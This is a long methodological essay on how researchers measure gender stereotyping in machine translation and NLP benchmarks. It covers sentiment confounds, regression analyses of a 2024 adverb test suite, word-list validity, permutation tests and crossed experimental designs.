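Prestigious and well-paid occupations nevertheless tend to have a masculine image, according to 1999 work by the psychologists Mary Ann Cejka and Alice Eagly that Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi cite. The published examples from the 2024 suite pair a nurse with a doctor and a secretary with a judge, and in both pairs the stereotypically male job is also the more prestigious one. A system that gave masculine forms to the person of higher status would show a gap in scores on such pairs. However, sentiment analysis is a different task from translation, and nobody has used these data to show that a job's status changes the gender in a translation.

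In the same experiment, the systems differed in which gender they favoured. The two simpler systems scored sentences about women higher than sentences about men, by 3.5 and 7.7 percentage points. In the film reviews, sentences with female nouns were also more positive on average. BERT scored sentences about women 4.0 points lower.

About half of BERT's difference comes from one pair of nouns. Sentences with "spinster" scored 40.4 points lower than sentences with "bachelor". Because this is one of 20 pairs, it contributes 40.4 / 20 = 2.0 points to the overall difference of 4.0. Gender can also be hard to separate from sentiment in a word like "spinster", whose basic meaning is an unmarried woman, because people rarely use the word positively.

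### Are stereotypes of women more favourable?

If people see women as nicer than men, even a carefully made list of feminine words will contain more pleasant words than a masculine list, producing the imbalance in the invented example. Alice Eagly and Antonio Mladinic found around 1990 that people attribute more favourable qualities to women than to men, especially when the respondents are women. In 1994 they named this the "women are wonderful" effect and suggested that it comes from associating women with care and nurturing. Consistent with this effect, Hosoda and Stone's students used more unfavourable attributes for men.

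*Backlash against gender stereotype-violating preschool children* reports a similar pattern in how adults judge descriptions of three-year-olds. On several measures, participants rated feminine descriptions more favourably than masculine ones, and girls more favourably than boys.

But the word "favourable" can refer to warmth or competence, which psychologists usually distinguish. *Stereotypes of Women and Men Across Gender Subgroups* reports ratings of many groups of women, and all except single women, lesbians and female artists received clearly different ratings for the two. If people see a group as warm but not very capable, its stereotype is favourable on one measure and unfavourable on the other.

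These beliefs also change. *Gender stereotypes have changed* combines 16 American opinion polls from 1946 to 2018, with about 30,000 respondents. More people came to associate women with traits like affection, and more came to see the sexes as equally competent. People still associated traits like ambition and courage more with men. These words are mostly flattering, so someone compiling word lists can choose distinctly masculine and feminine traits without making either list unpleasant.

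Sentiment ratings also depend on who gives them. In *Gender stereotypes in leadership*, women rated male leaders lower than men did on several pairs of adjectives. On two of those measures, men also rated female leaders lower than they rated male or typical leaders. Someone building a word list may therefore get a different balance of sentiment by collecting ratings from only one sex, or for words without context, than by asking about a particular role.

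The imbalance may be smaller in practice than in the invented example. Of the eight feminine traits that George and colleagues took from Hosoda and Stone, only "nagging" and "fussy" are plainly unfavourable. Of the ten masculine traits, "arrogant", "egotistical" and "boastful" are unfavourable, and "aggressive" usually is. If the other traits count as favourable, the feminine list is 75% favourable and the masculine list is 60% or 70%, depending on how "aggressive" is counted. A system that reacted to sentiment as strongly as the one in the invented example would then show a false gap of one to three points instead of ten.

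### Is sentiment a confounder or part of the stereotype?

If a stereotype is partly a belief about who is nice, removing sentiment from a test might remove some of what the test is meant to measure. Researchers can reasonably disagree about this.

One view is that sentiment is a confounder. The label on "gently" reflects a belief that gentle speech is typical of women, and the test is meant to show whether the system has learned that association. A system that uses feminine forms after anything pleasant may not have learned it. It would also use feminine forms after "gallantly" and "chivalrously", although "gallant" and "chivalrous" are among the most distinctively male words in the books Hoyle and colleagues studied. The distinction also matters for fixing the system, because adding training sentences in which men speak gently might change its response to "gently" without affecting its response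 to other pleasant adverbs.

The other view is that the sentiment is part of the stereotype. The word "nagging" itself expresses disapproval, and people direct that disapproval mainly at women. Peter Glick and Susan Fiske argue that sexism combines hostile beliefs about women with benevolent ones that sound like praise, as an article in the British magazine The Psychologist explains. A test restricted to neutral words would miss both kinds of belief. It would also miss the most troubling part of Google's Icelandic translations, which associated cleverness with men and stupidity with women.

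Favourable stereotypes can also do harm. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that a positive association between women and "attractive" can lead to discrimination if it weakens the association with "professional". *The Attitude of Work-Oriented and Family-Oriented Chinese Women Toward the Evaluations* found that when a man called women virtuous, work-oriented women disliked it more than family-oriented women did. They seemed to take this as a reminder of what their family role required.

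Many language researchers have in effect taken the second view. Stańczak and Augenstein (2021), in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, note that studies often use ratings of words' valence (how pleasant a word seems), dominance (how strong or weak) and arousal (how active or passive) as a proxy for gender bias. *Looking for a Handsome Carpenter! Debiasing GPT-3 Job Advertisements* (2022) treats badness, weakness and passiveness as possible parts of a female stereotype, and measures the share of words in an advertisement that score above 0.75 on any of the three scales. Including badness is hard to reconcile with Eagly and Mladinic's results. The measure also counts pleasant words, which people tend to associate with women, together with forceful words, which they associate with men.

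Dominance is the strongest reason to treat such ratings as part of the stereotype. If a researcher removed every difference in pleasantness, strength and activity between "forcefully" and "meekly", hardly anything would remain to make one masculine and the other feminine. Removing only the difference in pleasantness (valence) takes away less of the stereotype, because "forcefully" and "gently" can be about equally pleasant and still suggest different genders.

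Some evidence also links the favourability of words about women to women's position in society. *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (2026) looked for adjectives whose association with women in American word vectors varied with the pay gap. Adjectives more associated with women where the gap was smaller had higher valence and dominance ratings than those more associated with women where it was larger. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to dismiss sentiment as noise.

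Whether sentiment is a confounder depends on the claim. It is one when the claim is about a particular trait, such as that a system associates gentleness with women, and the researcher then needs to match the words for sentiment or adjust for it statistically. For the broader claim that the system describes men and women with unequal respect, sentiment is part of the evidence.

The adverb gap is a poor measure even for the broader claim. If each list in the invented example had five positive and five negative adverbs, both shares would be 30% and the gap would be zero, but the system would be just as likely as before to treat pleasant speakers as women. The 20-point difference between positive and negative adverbs measures this tendency, and it stays the same however the researcher divides the adverbs between the two lists.

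## Separating the stereotype effect from sentiment, type and single words

Researchers can separate the effect of stereotype from the effects of sentiment and adjective type by balancing or matching the words when they build a test, or by adjusting the results statistically afterwards. The adjustment works only if the word list contains enough different combinations of these properties, so it is safer to balance or match the words from the start.

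### Using the same adjectives on both sides

Dawkins, the 2024 suite's lead author, had already balanced an earlier test for sentiment. *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (Dawkins, 2021) uses coreference sentences that don't state anybody's gender, such as "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful." Here "they" means the nurse, since beauty is a reason for being liked. The test has 16 feminine and 16 masculine occupations, and 32 feminine adjectives, half positive ("gentle", "lovely") and half negative ("nagging", "fickle"). With a negative adjective, "disliked" replaces "liked".

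A sentence is pro-stereotypical if the adjective describes the person in the feminine occupation. Swapping the two occupations makes it anti-stereotypical. A coreference system from 2018 found the right person in 64.2% of the pro-stereotypical sentences and 46.8% of the anti-stereotypical ones, a gap of 17.4 points.

Because the same adjectives appear on both sides, their sentiment, type or rarity can't produce this gap alone. If the system handles "sprightly" badly, its accuracy should fall on both sides. Sentiment affected accuracy, which averaged 59.3% with positive adjectives and 51.6% with negative ones, but the gap was present for both, at 20.1 points for positive adjectives and 14.6 for negative ones. Dawkins tried ten versions of the system, with different word vectors and training data, and all ten had a gap for both kinds of adjective. The gap was larger for positive adjectives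 in four versions and for negative ones in six.

The test has no masculine adjectives, though, so the system may have favoured nurses and librarians whatever the adjective was, rather than linking feminine adjectives with feminine occupations. It chose the person in the feminine occupation in 64.2% of the pro-stereotypical sentences and 53.2% of the anti-stereotypical ones, where that choice was wrong, or 58.7% overall. Sentences with "brave" or "rational" would help to separate these explanations. The system would choose the nurse less often in those sentences if it relied on the stereotype, but still about 59% of the time if it had a general preference for nurses.

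Adjective type is also uncontrolled. Several of the positive adjectives describe appearance ("beauteous", "elegant"), but nearly all the negative ones describe conduct or circumstances ("whiny", "widowed"). A comparison of positive with negative adjectives is therefore partly a comparison of appearance with conduct or circumstances.

The masculine and feminine occupations also differ in status. The masculine list includes "president", "boss" and "judge", and the feminine list includes "maid", "cleaner" and "cashier". A system that linked praise with high-status jobs and criticism with low-status ones would have a smaller gap for positive adjectives than for negative ones. Six of the ten versions had that pattern, so status may have contributed to their gaps.

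SoWinoBias measures something that WinoBias doesn't. In one version, Dawkins removed the difference between "he" and "she" from the vectors of other words and added training sentences with the genders swapped. The WinoBias gap fell from 29.0 points to 2.1, but the SoWinoBias gap rose from 17.4 to 27.0. Evidently, weakening a system's link between occupations and pronouns doesn't necessarily weaken its link between occupations and adjectives.

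Equal numbers of positive and negative items are much less useful when the items have little else in common. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) compared stereotype bias in six language models on positive and negative English Reddit posts about gender. The average bias score was 0.200 for the positive posts and 0.293 for the negative ones. The numbers of positive and negative posts were balanced within each country, but the texts differed, so some of the difference in scores may come from their topics or wording.

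### Matching words on published ratings

In an adverb test, the adverb itself has the gender label, so the same adverb can't be used on both the feminine and masculine sides. The alternative is to pair each feminine adverb with a masculine one that is similar in other ways.

Published ratings make this fairly easy. *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025) scores 55,001 English words and phrases for valence, arousal and dominance. About eight native speakers rated each term on a seven-point scale, and their average was converted to a score from −1 to 1. Mohammad repeatedly split the raters into random halves, and the valence scores from the two halves correlated at 0.99. But one rater answering one step higher raises a word's score by about 0.04, so a difference of that size between two adverbs means very little.

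*The Glasgow Norms* (Scott, Keitel and colleagues, 2018) covers fewer words, 5,553, but has about 33 raters for each word and more scales, including familiarity and whether a word seems masculine or feminine. The words include adverbs. More positive words tended to seem more feminine (correlation 0.42), so if researchers ignore valence when choosing words, their feminine list will probably be more positive than their masculine one.

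The two sets define dominance differently. Scott and colleagues define it as how much control a person feels, while Mohammad asked whether the word itself is associated with power, competence and control. A word like "tyrant" is powerful in Mohammad's sense but may well make a reader feel controlled. Anyone compiling a word list should therefore take all the dominance scores from one source.

Neither difference matters for the basic procedure. In this invented example, someone compiling a word list has one masculine adverb and three feminine adverbs that could be paired with it.

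| Adverb | Valence | Arousal | Dominance | Uses per million words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.40 | 3.0 |
| Feminine A | 0.75 | −0.30 | −0.20 | 9.0 |
| Feminine B | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 2.5 |
| Feminine C | 0.35 | −0.25 | −0.35 | 2.0 |

Adverb A has a much higher valence than the masculine adverb and is three times as common. B is close in valence and frequency but has much higher arousal. C is the best match, because its valence and arousal are within 0.05 of the masculine adverb's and its frequency is within a factor of two. Frequencies are compared as ratios because a difference of nine uses per million is important between 1 and 10 but not between 101 and 110.

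C differs greatly from the masculine adverb in dominance, which is acceptable for most purposes. Mohammad told raters to count "submissive" and "cared-for" as low dominance and "in control" as high dominance, which comes close to describing the gender stereotype. Matching on dominance would rule out C and leave no pair.

Even if dominance is not matched, a list matched on valence will contain feminine adverbs that are less pleasant than usual, masculine adverbs that are more pleasant than usual, or both, because feminine words tend to be pleasant. The result applies to those adverbs and may not hold for more typical ones.

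Some evidence suggests that a stereotype effect remains when sentiment is held constant. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* compared attributes of the same sentiment by how far they moved the gender of characters in children's stories from a baseline. Positive numbers mean more male characters and negative numbers more female ones. Masculine attributes averaged +0.25 and feminine ones −0.32 when the sentiment was negative, and +0.10 and −0.45 when it was neutral.

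Sentiment also had its own effect in those stories. Positive attributes moved the average towards female characters (−0.10) even when they included a strong male stereotype. A test that compared negative masculine words with positive feminine ones would therefore have overstated the stereotype's effect.

### Neutral words as controls

Matched pairs still need neutral words for comparison, because the WiBeMT results suggest that adding any word may change the output.

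*Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) measured the probabilities that language models gave to "she" and "he" as the next word after sentences such as "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store". One control was a matching sentence with a general phrase ("Someone shopped at some store"). The other was a set of 21 neutral concepts, such as a coffee shop, alongside 124 concepts labelled masculine or feminine.

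They report the change in the log odds of "she" against "he", where an increase of 0.69 doubles the odds. In the small model Llama 3.2 3B, feminine concepts raised the log odds by 1.27 compared with the general phrase, neutral concepts raised them by 0.48, and masculine concepts lowered them by 0.24. Compared with the neutral concepts, the feminine ones raised the log odds by 0.79 and the masculine ones lowered them by 0.72, so the two effects were about the same size. The feminine effect looks about five times as large as the masculine one if both are compared with the general phrase instead.

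The same correction barely changes the results for another model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Its neutral concepts lowered the log odds by 0.07, which leaves an effect of 1.26 for feminine concepts and 0.15 for masculine ones. The imbalance is probably real, although the comparison is imperfect because one of the six categories has no neutral concepts.

As another control, Chen and colleagues tested whether the cue has to describe the person by writing sentences in which somebody merely walked past the cosmetics store. In those sentences, feminine concepts raised the share of female answers from 14.2% to 34.8%, averaged over nine models. Across all the labelled concepts, the shift was 73% as large as when the person shopped there or otherwise took part. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from the word's presence rather than from an inference about the person.

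The same may be true of "gently". A test could move the adverb away from the speaker, for example by adding "Somebody on the radio was talking gently" after a plain "I said". If the translation still became more feminine, the system would be reacting to something besides how the speaker talks.

### Reading the 2024 regressions

Dawkins and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate the effect of each property while holding the others constant. The method predicts the log odds of a feminine form among the gendered translations:

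log odds = intercept + adverb's label + adjective's label + adjective's sentiment + adjective's type

The intercept is the log odds for the starting case, here a positive adjective about character with no gender stereotype, in a sentence without an adverb. For ONLINE-W in Spanish, it is −1.73. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)) converts log odds *x* into a chance, which here is 15%. The coefficient for a feminine adverb is 1.61, so adding one raises the log odds to −0.12 and the chance to 47%. The table applies each change separately to the starting case.

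| Change | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | Chance of a feminine form (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 15 |
| Feminine adverb | 1.61 | 5.0 | 47 |
| Masculine adverb | −0.42 | 0.66 | 10 |
| Feminine adjective | 1.96 | 7.1 | 56 |
| Masculine adjective | −0.89 | 0.41 | 7 |
| Adjective about appearance | 0.63 | 1.9 | 25 |
| Negative adjective | −0.44 | 0.64 | 10 |

The feminine adverb adds 32 percentage points, an adjective about appearance adds 10, and a negative adjective subtracts 5. On these figures, the adverb matters much more than the adjective's sentiment or type. The adjective's own stereotype matters even more than the adverb. The estimate for masculine adverbs is too uncertain to show that they had any effect (*p* = 0.20).

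The suite also has regressions for the ambiguous character sentences, in which a label for the description ("the pretty nurse") replaces the label for the adverb. In most of them, the description had a much larger effect than any property of the adjective in the dialogue. IKUN in Icelandic was an exception, with coefficients of 0.60 for a feminine description, 0.80 for a negative adjective and 0.69 for an adjective about appearance.

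The effect of sentiment in these sentences depends on the language. For Claude 3.5, the coefficient for a negative adjective was −0.56 in Spanish, −0.31 in Czech and +0.91 in Icelandic. For characters with a feminine description, changing a positive adjective to a negative one lowered the chance of a feminine form from 44% to 31% in Spanish but raised it from 38% to 61% in Icelandic. The other systems fit this pattern fairly well. All three Icelandic coefficients were positive, and five of the six Spanish and Czech coefficients were negative.

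The difference may arise because Icelandic texts associate negative words with women more often, which would agree with the earlier finding about character adjectives in Google Translate. It could also come from which adjectives remained in the analysis. The regressions leave out neutral translations, and an adjective with a single form in Spanish may have separate masculine and feminine forms in Icelandic, so the adjectives analyzed differ between the languages.

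The Icelandic pattern doesn't extend to the adverb sentences. GPT-4's coefficient for negative adjectives was +0.34 in the character sentences and −0.22 in the adverb sentences, although the second figure could be due to chance. For IKUN, the coefficient fell from 0.80 to −0.01. A correction for sentiment that works for one kind of sentence may therefore fail for another, even with the same system and language.

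The type coefficients also vary. In CUNI-MH's Czech translations, an adjective about appearance multiplied the odds of a feminine form by 1.8 in the adverb sentences but by 0.46 in the character sentences, and both results are statistically significant. This suggests that the effect of type depends on something the regressions leave out, perhaps sentiment or particular words.

### What the regressions leave out

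The most important omission is the adverb's sentiment. Without it, the coefficient of 1.61 measures the combined effect of everything the feminine adverbs have in common, including any pleasantness.

Adding the adverb's sentiment to the regression would help only if each gender had both pleasant and unpleasant adverbs. Even then, six adverbs are too few to estimate the effects of gender label, valence, arousal and frequency at once.

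Guilbeault and Desikan could make such an adjustment because they had about 13,000 words. The weak link they found between masculine and abstract words stayed about as strong after they controlled for valence, arousal, dominance, frequency, length, part of speech and two other properties.

The regressions also have only one sentiment coefficient for both types of adjective, so opposite effects on character and appearance words, like those in the Icelandic study, could cancel out. One extra term fixes this:

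log odds = … + *a* × negative + *b* × appearance + *c* × (negative and appearance)

"Negative" and "appearance" are each 1 when the adjective has that property and 0 otherwise. The effect of a negative meaning is then *a* for character adjectives and *a* + *c* for appearance adjectives. If a negative meaning raises the log odds by 0.6 for character adjectives and lowers them by 0.6 for appearance adjectives, *a* is 0.6 and *c* is −1.2.

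Another way is to fit separate regressions and compare them. *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026) first used a single regression on the persona's gender, personality and occupation, the language and the model, then repeated it separately for male and female personas, and for English and Hindi, to see whether personality had different effects in each group. In the Icelandic problem, character and appearance adjectives need separate regressions too.

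The baseline in the 2024 regressions is a sentence with no adverb, so each coefficient can include the effect of adding any adverb. The difference between the masculine and feminine coefficients is a safer measure than either one alone because it removes this shared effect. In Czech, CUNI-MH's coefficients were −3.26 for masculine adverbs and 0.05 for feminine ones, a difference of 3.31. If adding any adverb lowered the log odds by 1, both stereotypes would have effects of their own, −2.26 for masculine and +1.05 for feminine, and the difference would still be 3.31.

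The analysis also leaves out neutral translations. If negative adjectives got a neutral translation more often in one condition, the remaining masculine and feminine forms would no longer come from comparable adjectives. A regression with three outcomes (masculine, feminine and neutral) would keep every translation whose form the researchers could classify. Dawkins and colleagues released the labeled vocabulary and the classified translations, so others could fit this regression and add the missing sentiment-and-type term without repeating the translations.

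### Why "pretty nurse" can't be divided

A new regression cannot separate the effect of the adjective from that of the occupation in "the pretty nurse" and "the strong doctor", because the two words in each phrase always have the same gender label. In this invented example, two systems get the same results on the suite but react to different words. The figures are percentages of feminine forms.

| Description | System A | System B |
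|---|---|---|
| Pretty nurse | 50 | 50 |
| Strong nurse | 40 | 20 |
| Pretty doctor | 20 | 40 |
| Strong doctor | 10 | 10 |

The suite contains only the first and last rows, so both systems have a gap of 40 points. The middle rows show that changing the occupation shifts System A's score by 30 points and changing the adjective shifts it by 10, while for System B the occupation accounts for 10 points and the adjective for 30. This difference matters for improving the systems, because training on more sentences about female doctors would help System A more than System B.

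The two words might also reinforce each other, so that "pretty nurse" is more feminine than the separate effects would predict. A researcher can check for this by testing all four combinations.

The joined cues also carry sentiment. "Prudish" and "chaste", the suite's words for secretaries, appear in SoWinoBias, the first as a negative adjective and the second as a positive one. "Gentle" appears there too. Hillary Dawkins led both projects, so the feminine vocabulary of the 2024 suite probably came partly from SoWinoBias. Dawkins took those adjectives from Hoyle and colleagues' study of books, so some of the suite's labels are likely to rest on more than the list-makers' own judgement. These descriptive adjectives already have sentiment labels, which a new regression could include.

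### Why six adverbs are so few

The adverb regressions give very small *p*-values (about 0.0000005 for ONLINE-W's feminine adverbs in Spanish), but these are weaker evidence against chance than they seem. The calculation treats every sentence as a separate piece of evidence, although the published template has only three masculine and three feminine adverbs. Repeating "gently" with 130 adjectives gives a precise estimate of the effect of "gently" but no information about the effect of "tenderly".

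The psychologist Herbert Clark argued in 1973 that researchers have to treat the words in a language experiment as a sample, as they already do with the people. This is necessary because they usually want to draw conclusions about a whole class of words, such as feminine adverbs, and not only about the few they used. A result that depends on one unusual word may disappear when somebody repeats the test with other words.

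An invented example shows how much the results of the two approaches can differ. Three feminine adverbs lead to feminine forms in 85%, 12% and 8% of the sentences, and three masculine ones in 11%, 10% and 9%. The averages are 35% and 10%. With 390 sentences on each side, a test that counts sentences would give overwhelming evidence of a difference, even though two of the three feminine adverbs have practically no effect.

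A permutation test treats each adverb as one unit. If the gender labels made no difference, any three of the six adverbs could just as well have been the "feminine" ones. There are 20 ways to choose three from six, and the researcher calculates the gap for each. In the example, 12 of the 20 choices give a gap of at least 25 points in either direction, so *p* is 12/20, or 0.60.

With only six adverbs, even a perfect result can't reach the usual standard of 0.05. Suppose that every feminine adverb produces far more feminine forms than every masculine one. The real labels then give the largest gap of the 20, but exchanging all the labels gives an equally large gap in the opposite direction. The lowest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10. The number of arrangements grows quickly as the lists get longer:

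| Adverbs on each side | Possible arrangements | Lowest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 12,870 | 0.0002 |

Four feminine and four masculine adverbs would be enough to get a p-value below 0.05 only if every feminine adverb scored higher than every masculine one. If the adverbs are in matched pairs, the researcher swaps the labels within each pair and needs at least six pairs to get below 0.05 (2/64 = 0.031).

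The adverb effect in the 2024 suite may still be real. The gaps are large and appear in many systems and three languages. But all the systems translated the same adverbs, so testing more systems can't show whether other adverbs would have the same effect. If the researchers varied which of the suite's 29 adverbs they used from one adjective to the next, the real sample is larger than six, and a permutation test could use that larger sample.

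Adding more adjectives doesn't solve the problem either. If adverbs with the same label have a standard deviation of 15 points, the gap between two lists' averages has a standard error of 15 × √(2/*n*), where *n* is the number of adverbs in each list. That is about 12 points with three adverbs per list and 5 points with 20, however many adjectives are used.

Other studies have already used words as the unit of analysis. Dawkins (2021) tested whether feminine adjectives were closer to feminine than to masculine occupations in word vectors by repeatedly dividing the 32 occupations at random. Chen and colleagues based their significance tests on concepts instead of sentences. They reported that 111 of the 124 concepts shifted the odds in the expected direction when the person took part in the activity, which is reassuring because a few strong words couldn't produce that count.

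### A crossed design

In a crossed design, every level of one property appears with every level of the others. For the adverb sentences, it could look like this:

1. Choose 48 manner adverbs, eight for each combination of gender label (masculine, feminine or neutral) and sentiment (positive or negative). Match the six groups as closely as possible on arousal and frequency, and have readers confirm the gender labels.
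2. Choose 40 adjectives without a gender stereotype, ten for each combination of sentiment and type.
3. Put every adverb with every adjective, and add each adjective once without an adverb. This makes 48 × 40 + 40 = 1,960 sentences, fewer than a third of the passages in the 2024 suite.
4. Record masculine, feminine and neutral translations for every sentence.

Comparing a system's results for feminine and masculine adverbs of the same sentiment isolates the effect of the stereotype, while comparing positive and negative adverbs with the same gender label isolates that of sentiment. Comparing both genders with gender-neutral adverbs shows whether the masculine or the feminine ones caused the change.

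The regression should include the adverb's label and sentiment, the combination of the two, and the combination of the adjective's sentiment and type. It should also be a mixed-effects model, which allows each adverb and adjective to have its own effect, above or below its group's average. This makes the estimates suitably less certain when words with the same label behave differently. A chart with one point for each adverb would be just as useful, because readers could see whether two or three words were responsible for the result.

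The character sentences need all four combinations of adjective and occupation, with several words of each kind. Choosing masculine and feminine occupations of similar status would also help. Determined versions, with "he said" or "she said" in place of "I said", would show whether any of these effects remain when the text gives the person's gender.

The hardest part would be finding eight good adverbs for each of the six groups. "Gallantly" and "suavely" are plausible positive masculine adverbs, and "shrilly" and "fussily" are plausible negative feminine ones. If readers don't agree on enough words, using five or six per group would be better than adding doubtful ones. Five would still give ten feminine and ten masculine adverbs, and 184,756 possible arrangements for the permutation test.

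## Deciding whether the word lists measure stereotyping

A crossed design would show whether feminine adverbs as a group change a system's output, but not whether that change counts as stereotyping. Researchers can't observe stereotyping in a translation system directly, so they infer it from things they can observe, such as word endings.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, borrowed a distinction from the social sciences for such cases. The construct is the abstract thing a researcher wants to measure, and its operationalization is the procedure that produces a number. For example, a researcher might use income to measure socioeconomic status. Even an accurate income figure could mislead, because a wealthy artist who earns little would get a low score.

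Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapted a related framework from political science to generative AI. It has four levels, which could look like this for "gently":

1. The background concept is everything people might mean by gender stereotyping.
2. The systematized concept is one explicit definition tied to something observable. For example, a system stereotypes manner of speaking if it treats gentle speech as a sign that the speaker is a woman.
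3. The measurement instrument is the list containing "gently", the test sentences, the dictionary search and the formula for the gap.
4. The measurement is the result, such as CUNI-MH's gap of 57.1 points in Czech.

Wallach and colleagues separate the second level from the third so that people who don't build tests, including those the systems affect, can help decide what a test should measure. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024), the same team observed that machine learning researchers tend to skip the second level. Dawkins and colleagues also skip it in their 2024 test suite, where they give each adverb a gender label without spelling out the belief behind it. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) includes full written specifications for concepts such as hate speech, and a similar specification for "women speak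 gently" would fill the gap.

### Does the list say what a stereotype is and whom it harms?

*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) used this framework to audit four well-known tests, StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, WinoBias and Winogender. The first two check whether a language model prefers stereotyped sentences to alternatives. The paper's title comes from a StereoSet item in which "I really like Norwegian salmon" (with "Norwegian" misspelled) precedes a sentence about an exchange student who stars either in art shows or on the football team. StereoSet classes this item as a test of racial stereotypes, but it's hard to say what the stereotype is.

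Four of the researchers looked for faults in about 100 items from each set and in all 120 Winogender templates. The table's last column also counts items whose only faults were basic, such as spelling or grammar errors.

| Test | No faults (%) | No faults, or only basic ones (%) |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, one sentence | 6 | 10 |
| StereoSet, two sentences | 0 | 9 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3 | 7 |
| WinoBias, solvable from grammar | 38 | 48 |
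| WinoBias, needing world knowledge | 22 | 28 |
| Winogender | 58 | 59 |

Proofreading would therefore fix few of the items. In one WinoBias sentence, a labourer persuades a clerk to give up "because he was stronger" or "because she was stronger". The sentence is meant to test a stereotype about labourers, but it also involves one about strength. Winogender pairs each occupation with a supposedly neutral person, but Blodgett and colleagues thought "homeowner" wasn't neutral.

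The occupation tests did much better than the other two, probably because researchers wrote their sentences, while StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs relied on crowd workers. The audit's figures also depend on who judges the sentences. An experienced editor annotated the same samples and recorded only seven faults in Winogender, which means at most 6% of the templates were faulty, compared with 42% by the researchers' count. Blodgett and colleagues think the editor's counts are probably too low, but a difference this large still makes the 58% for Winogender uncertain. The editor found more faults in WinoBias, with 28 unnatural sentences, 12 grammar problems and 10 logical failures in about 100 items.

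Blodgett and colleagues say that a test should define stereotyping, but they don't insist on a particular definition. The choice of definition matters for the adverb "gently". *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) defines gender stereotyping as ascribing characteristics to individuals based solely on their gender. By that definition, a system stereotypes if it assumes that somebody is gentle because she is a woman. The adverb test instead checks whether a system infers a speaker's gender from gentle speech. A system could make the second kind of inference without the first. For example, it could reasonably guess that a nurse is a woman, since most nurses are, without expecting women to be nurses.

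A list's labels should match the direction of the test. Misersky and colleagues asked what share of nurses are women, which suits a test that goes from occupation to gender. Psychologists' trait ratings often concern what people think women are like, which suits a test that goes from gender to trait. This is another reason to have readers guess the speaker's gender from "gently" rather than rate how gently women speak.

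A test-maker also needs to state which harm the test measures. A Czech sentence in which a speaker calls herself brave contains no stereotype, even if the system chose the feminine form because of "gently". The stereotype appears only in the pattern across many translations. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) describes a similar difficulty with FairPrism, a dataset of text labelled for stereotyping. Under FairPrism's guidelines, statements about social groups count as "very" stereotyping, and statements about individuals who might belong to those groups count as only "somewhat" stereotyping. Neither label fits a translation that refers to a gentle man as a woman but says nothing about women in general. This misgenders him, and a test-maker mainly concerned about misgendering should give more weight to the determined cases.

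### Do the words stand for the concept?

In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 widely cited papers on measuring bias in text. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier bias research, and six borrowed words from the social sciences. The papers often didn't explain why they used particular words, and Antoniak and Mimno couldn't find the complete list for one paper.

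Some lists already contained the associations they were supposed to test. One list for domestic work included "mom" and "mum", so it would seem close to women in almost any text. Another, for ugliness, included "fat" and "wrinkled", which builds in a judgement about weight and age.

To see how much the choice of words matters, Antoniak and Mimno imagined a scholar asking whether reviews of romance novels portray women more negatively than reviews of history books and biographies do. They trained word vectors on each set of reviews, then measured how close six published lists of female words were to a list of unpleasant words. The six lists gave similar results for the romance reviews but very different ones for the history and biography reviews. The genres therefore differed clearly with some lists and not at all with others.

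This is a serious problem for anyone who uses only one list, but the six lists weren't equally good substitutes. One consisted of words like "woman" and "she", while another included "baker", "nanny" and "socialite". A list of stereotyped occupations reflects beliefs about women's work, so it should produce a different result from a list of words that mean "woman".

Borrowing words from earlier lists can also make their labels look better supported than they are. WiBeMT, for example, took some of its adjectives from Garg and colleagues, who had taken personality traits from surveys by Williams and others. If two tests that share a source both label "gentle" as feminine, the two labels may rest on the same evidence.

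Antoniak and Mimno would keep word lists, which they call useful and probably unavoidable. They recommend tracing where each list came from, publishing it in full with the reasons for its words, and comparing it with alternatives. The 2024 suite partly meets the second recommendation, because its full vocabulary and labels are public. A permutation test doesn't replace comparison with other lists, because it only rearranges words already on the list.

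Longer lists also help. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (Selvam, Dev and colleagues, 2022) used a test in which a model reads "The doctor bought a bagel" and decides whether "The man bought a bagel" follows. The right answer is that it might or might not be true. The paper scored five models on 100 random samples, each with about 16 of the test's 164 occupations. The score ranges of three models overlapped considerably, so which of them looked most biased could depend on the occupations drawn. Scores varied less with larger samples, which is another reason to use more than the six adverbs in the published template.

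### Are the scores repeatable?

A measure is reliable if it gives about the same answer when researchers repeat it with changes that shouldn't matter. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) explains why they should distinguish reliability from validity. If a test fails because it is unreliable, the theory behind it may still be sound, and changing the sentences or words may be enough to fix the test. If the test reliably measures the wrong thing, researchers have to reconsider the theory.

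Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, checked scores from word vectors, one source of labels for adjectives and adverbs. They used three collections of text and two programs for making vectors, and for each combination they made 32 sets of vectors that differed only in the random numbers used during training.

The random numbers made little difference to most words. In one collection, only 0.1% of all words had clearly poor reliability, but this was about ten times the rate among the 10,000 most common English words, so rare adverbs such as "debonairly" may be slightly less reliable. Words meant to represent the same concept also mostly agreed with each other, but this depended on the text. A set of mathematics words was much more consistent in posts from a science forum than in posts from a history forum.

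The choice of formula was a bigger problem. Du and colleagues compared three scoring rules and found low agreement between them for most words. Garg and colleagues had found that their two formulas gave nearly identical results, but both measured closeness to the same gendered words. One of Du and colleagues' rules instead counts how many of a word's 100 nearest neighbours lean towards each gender.

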